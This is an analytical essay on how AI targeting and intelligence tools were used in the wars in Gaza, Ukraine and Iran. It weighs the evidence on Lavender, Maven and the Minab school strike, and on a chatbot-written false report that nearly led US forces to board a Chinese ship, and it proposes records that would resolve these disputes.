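The Vincennes investigators had tapes, and the Pentagon published much of their report within two months. Armed forces have released almost no comparable records from the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. The public relies on official statements, a few named sources and many anonymous ones. Officials may have reason to hide mistakes, though reporters can hold them to what they said. An anonymous officer may know more, but readers cannot check how much he saw. When no source explains what the software did, commentators have often inferred it from the number of strikes.

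### Lavender, Gospel and the twenty-second review

The Israeli military has used at least two targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that a targeting system had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas intelligence staff used to find about 50 a year.

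The most serious claims about Lavender come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* for an article published in April 2024. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. Keating summarises the article as reporting that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

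Checking a target's sex would catch very few errors. If 100 of 1,000 names were wrong and 10 of those were women, the check would remove those 10 and leave 90 wrong names among 990, reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to about 9. Twenty seconds might be enough if a colleague had already spent an hour on the file, but the officers said commanders did not require anyone to examine the intelligence behind a name.

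The 10 per cent figure is also uncertain. It reportedly came from the army's own check of several hundred names, and if the checkers used the same intelligence as the software, they would have missed any mistakes in that intelligence. Taking 10 per cent of 37,000 does not give the number of people wrongly killed, because the military did not strike everyone on the list.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told *The Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides disagree less about the software than it seems, because a database that combines records and helps an officer pick out a person is a decision-support system even if the military doesn't call it one. They mainly disagree about the independent examination.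 Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the rules, since the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they say happened. The experiment in which Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted analysts cannot settle this dispute, because the participants were not working through a list of targets in wartime.

Later reporting focuses more on the limits that commanders set for civilian deaths. The officers who spoke to *+972* said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter. In December 2024 *The New York Times*, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars the limit had usually been much lower. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said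 that it still obeyed the law.

A limit of this kind can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 homes, aiming at one man in each. If 100 of those men are not fighters and each strike also kills four other civilians, 4,100 civilians die. Flawless software would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 500 of them. A rule that halved the number of other civilians killed in each strike would have saved 2,000. But the limit's effect also depends on the software, because a permissive limit leads to fewer deaths when an army can find only a few targets.

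### What the Ukrainian figures measure

Most claims that targeting decisions in Ukraine now take minutes instead of hours come from officials and from companies that supply the software. One of the more specific claims is about GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that takes a target's position from a drone or a spotter and assigns a gun to fire at it. Press reports in 2022 said it had cut targeting time from about 20 minutes to one minute.

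The GIS Arta figure is weak evidence about how AI affects human judgement, because the 20 minutes included waiting as well as thinking. If telephone calls took 17 of those minutes and judgement took three, the program could have saved most of the time just by replacing the calls, though the time for judgement would still have fallen to a minute or less. Assigning the nearest free gun is also a different task from recognising a target.

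Haste may also do less harm on a front line than in a town, because many of the targets are guns and vehicles in places that most civilians have left. Drone crews can often watch where a shell lands, which gives them the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

### The pace of the war with Iran

American officials have been open about using AI against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in March 2026 that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of using "every tool of AI", according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Neither statement shows which targets the software proposed or how often officers rejected them.

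O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. That averages just over 400 a day after the first day.

A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a review, because planners can prepare targets before a war starts and several people can work at once. For example, twenty reviewers working eight hours a day for ten days would have had 96 minutes for each of the 1,000 targets, though they could also have spent only ten seconds on each.

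*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by the Los Angeles Times, provides better evidence of haste. Anonymous officials involved in a Pentagon investigation told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. With Maven, which combines more than 150 kinds of data, they did much of this work in several minutes.

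### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports 168 dead.

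The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June that "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

Bloomberg's sources said the school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and that the main military intelligence database still listed the site as a Guard facility. By their account, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the database. Before the war, staff fed the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

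Outsiders can check part of this account against commercial satellite images, which show walls separating the school from the base by 2017 and a football pitch and brightly painted walls in 2018. But NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. An image taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. The image may have been older than reported, or already seven years old when somebody last reviewed the site. In either case, the officials needed a newer one. It is also possible that the image showed the changes and the officials missed them, in which case they needed to examine it more carefully.

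None of this proves that AI nominated the school. People had classified the site as military years before Maven processed it. The word "recommended" could mean that the software ranked the school highly, or that a planner using the software chose it. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has a commercial interest in saying this, but the public evidence does not contradict it.

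The officials still blame over-reliance on AI because some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear what gave them that idea. If they took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the site, they made an error of omission. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. A much simpler program could not have recognised a school, but it could have listed every target whose latest image was more than two years old so that somebody could check them.

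Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in the planning. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

A United Nations fact-finding mission was harsher. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike and another that day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. Its report is not binding. Its criticism applies regardless of what Maven did, because an attacker has to verify a target however it got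 onto the list.

The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. The investigation began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. Until it does, the account of how Maven handled the school rests on anonymous sources, some of whom may prefer to blame software and staff cuts rather than the officers who approved the strike.

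### A Chinese ship and a well-formatted report

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) cites four anonymous sources who said that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because of a false claim about its cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details.

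The episode began when US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. It is not clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent out the report.

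Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

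The source of the claim became harder to see at each step. When the chatbot merged the manifest, the public information and the intercepts into one answer, the analyst could no longer easily tell which of them, if any, pointed to nuclear components. The second use of AI removed the signs that the answer had come from a chat. Commanders received a report that The Maritime Executive described as "formatted like any other", and they would normally assume that an analyst had weighed the sources in such a document. Because the report circulated widely, many readers had never dealt with the analyst and had no particular reason to ask how he or she had reached the conclusion.

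The format added no evidence about the cargo, but it could have made readers more confident in the claim. Suppose that 95 per cent of reports in the standard format are right, and that 60 per cent of a chatbot's answers to questions like this are right. A commander who requires 90 per cent confidence before boarding a Chinese ship would not act on the chatbot's answer, but would act on the same claim once it was in a report.

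Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, but not of the commanders if they did not know that a machine had produced the claim. They relied too much on a document that they probably thought a colleague had written, and a course on the limits of AI would not have warned them about it. They would have had a reason to check if the report had labelled which conclusions came from a chatbot and which intercepts or manifest entries supported them.

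Officials caught the error by tracing the claim back to its origin. Rereading the report for plausibility would probably have failed, since a fluent, properly formatted report gives few signs of being wrong. It is not known what made officials look again; it could have been a routine procedure or one person's unease. They caught the error very late, after the analyst, whoever released the report and the staff who planned the boarding had all let the claim through.

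CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell how easy the mistake was to make. Many industrial goods also have nuclear uses, and a hurried analyst without a chatbot might have made the same error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in information while seeing less of its source. She was judging how believable the story was, and did not claim to have witnessed the events.

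One of CNN's sources said this was not an isolated case. Veteran officials also told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may be more inclined to trust AI. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of false reports written with or without AI.

### The January strategy and the September hearing

In January 2026, a few months before the ship incident, Hegseth announced the Pentagon's "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". According to a memo quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, all of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff would get direct access to leading AI models, whatever the classification of their work. Hegseth said the department would encourage experimentation and remove bureaucratic barriers. The plan also includes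 projects to build AI into battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making.

The people who do a job often find the best uses for a new tool, which is a reason to give everybody access. But officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different tools under inconsistent safety standards, and that there is no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI output before acting on it. If one in a hundred of the three million users asks a question that matters each day, and one answer in a thousand is wrong and goes unnoticed, the department would have 30 undetected errors a day. Most would be harmless, but a few could end up in intelligence reports.

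On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN published its story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough. Oliverio reports that they also warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results. The ship incident fits this warning, because people were involved at every stage but prepared an armed boarding before any of them authenticated the report. A person did eventually stop the boarding, so the case also supports those who want to keep human approval and give it more time.

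### Whether faster targeting means more destruction

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that even if reviewers had enough time and made no mistakes, AI could make wars more destructive by increasing the number of lawful targets that an army can find. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them. Armies have often left lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike them all, a limit that AI weakens.

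Shereshevsky's illustration compares people who identify 100 lawful targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, which is about 180 times as many. If the army struck every target, the average civilian harm per strike would have to fall by over 99 per cent for the total to stay the same.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. A strike could be presumed illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or armies could be allowed to use the software only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

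He also describes the argument as theoretical. Armies destroyed whole cities before they had targeting software, and a state determined to bomb widely might do so with or without it. To isolate the software's effect, a researcher would have to compare similar campaigns fought under similar orders, and such pairs are rare.

The main reply is that AI can reduce the harm from each strike. Shereshevsky accepts that it may help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. Speed can help too, because an officer who finds a launcher quickly may be able to hit it in open country before it reaches a village. The War on the Rocks commentary adds that commanders could use AI to improve oversight, for example by having a second system challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

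These benefits are possible, but an army gets them only if its commanders use the saved time to pursue them. According to the officials, commanders preparing the attack on Iran used faster list-making to meet a demand for a huge first day of strikes, while the civilian-harm teams shrank. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. Palantir built its check for old intelligence after the Minab strike, which suggests that nobody had insisted on it before.

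High volume might also save lives if it ended wars sooner, but the war in Iran gives little support to that hope so far. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, Cooper told the White House that the list of targets had been "mostly exhausted", yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. One war cannot show whether a slower campaign would have lasted longer.

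Reviewers who work faster may also consider fewer questions. The War on the Rocks commentary describes British practice, in which a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser on whether it would be wise. It gives the hypothetical example of a commander who is a lawful target but is in secret talks about a ceasefire. A program can apply a set limit on civilian deaths, but deciding whether to risk the talks takes knowledge and time that a reviewer with a long list of targets may not have. Reviewers could then judge the law correctly every time and still approve strikes that their own government would regret.

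### Records that would settle the disputes

Armies probably hold much of the evidence that could resolve these arguments, because targeting software can log when a user opens a file, what the screen showed and what the user decided.

| Dispute | Record needed | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officers in Gaza merely stamped names | Time spent on each name, rejections by each officer, and later findings on who the person was | Real review would reject wrong names more often than right ones |
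| Whether software or permissive rules did more harm in Gaza | For each strike, the number of civilian deaths expected, permitted and found | Many deaths in strikes on correctly identified fighters would point to the rules |
| Whether Maven nominated the school | The log showing who entered the site, how the software ranked it and who chose it for the first day | A low rank followed by a planner's choice would largely clear the software of selecting it |
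| Whether AI makes false intelligence reports more common | Corrections to reports written with and without AI, on similar subjects | A higher rate of corrections with AI would support CNN's sources, if checks were equally strict |
| Whether software weakens restraint | Lawful targets found, struck and deliberately left alone, before and after its arrival | A rising number of strikes and a falling share left alone would support Shereshevsky and Shany |

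Investigators would learn little from review times or rejection rates unless they also knew which nominations were wrong and whether each error came from an old database entry, a bad image label, a chatbot or a person. A slow reviewer may be waiting for a page to load, and an officer who rejects many names may be doing so at random.

Lewis considers checking results afterwards more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Investigators could examine a random sample instead of every strike. If they drew 400 of the 13,000 targets and found that 5 per cent were mistakes, the true share would probably lie between about 3 and 7 per cent. The sample would have to include strikes that nobody had complained about, because families in a remote village may have no way to reach a journalist.

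Of these records, the Minab report may be the closest to release. A draft defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by not finishing the report, which officials have described as "all-but-complete" for months.
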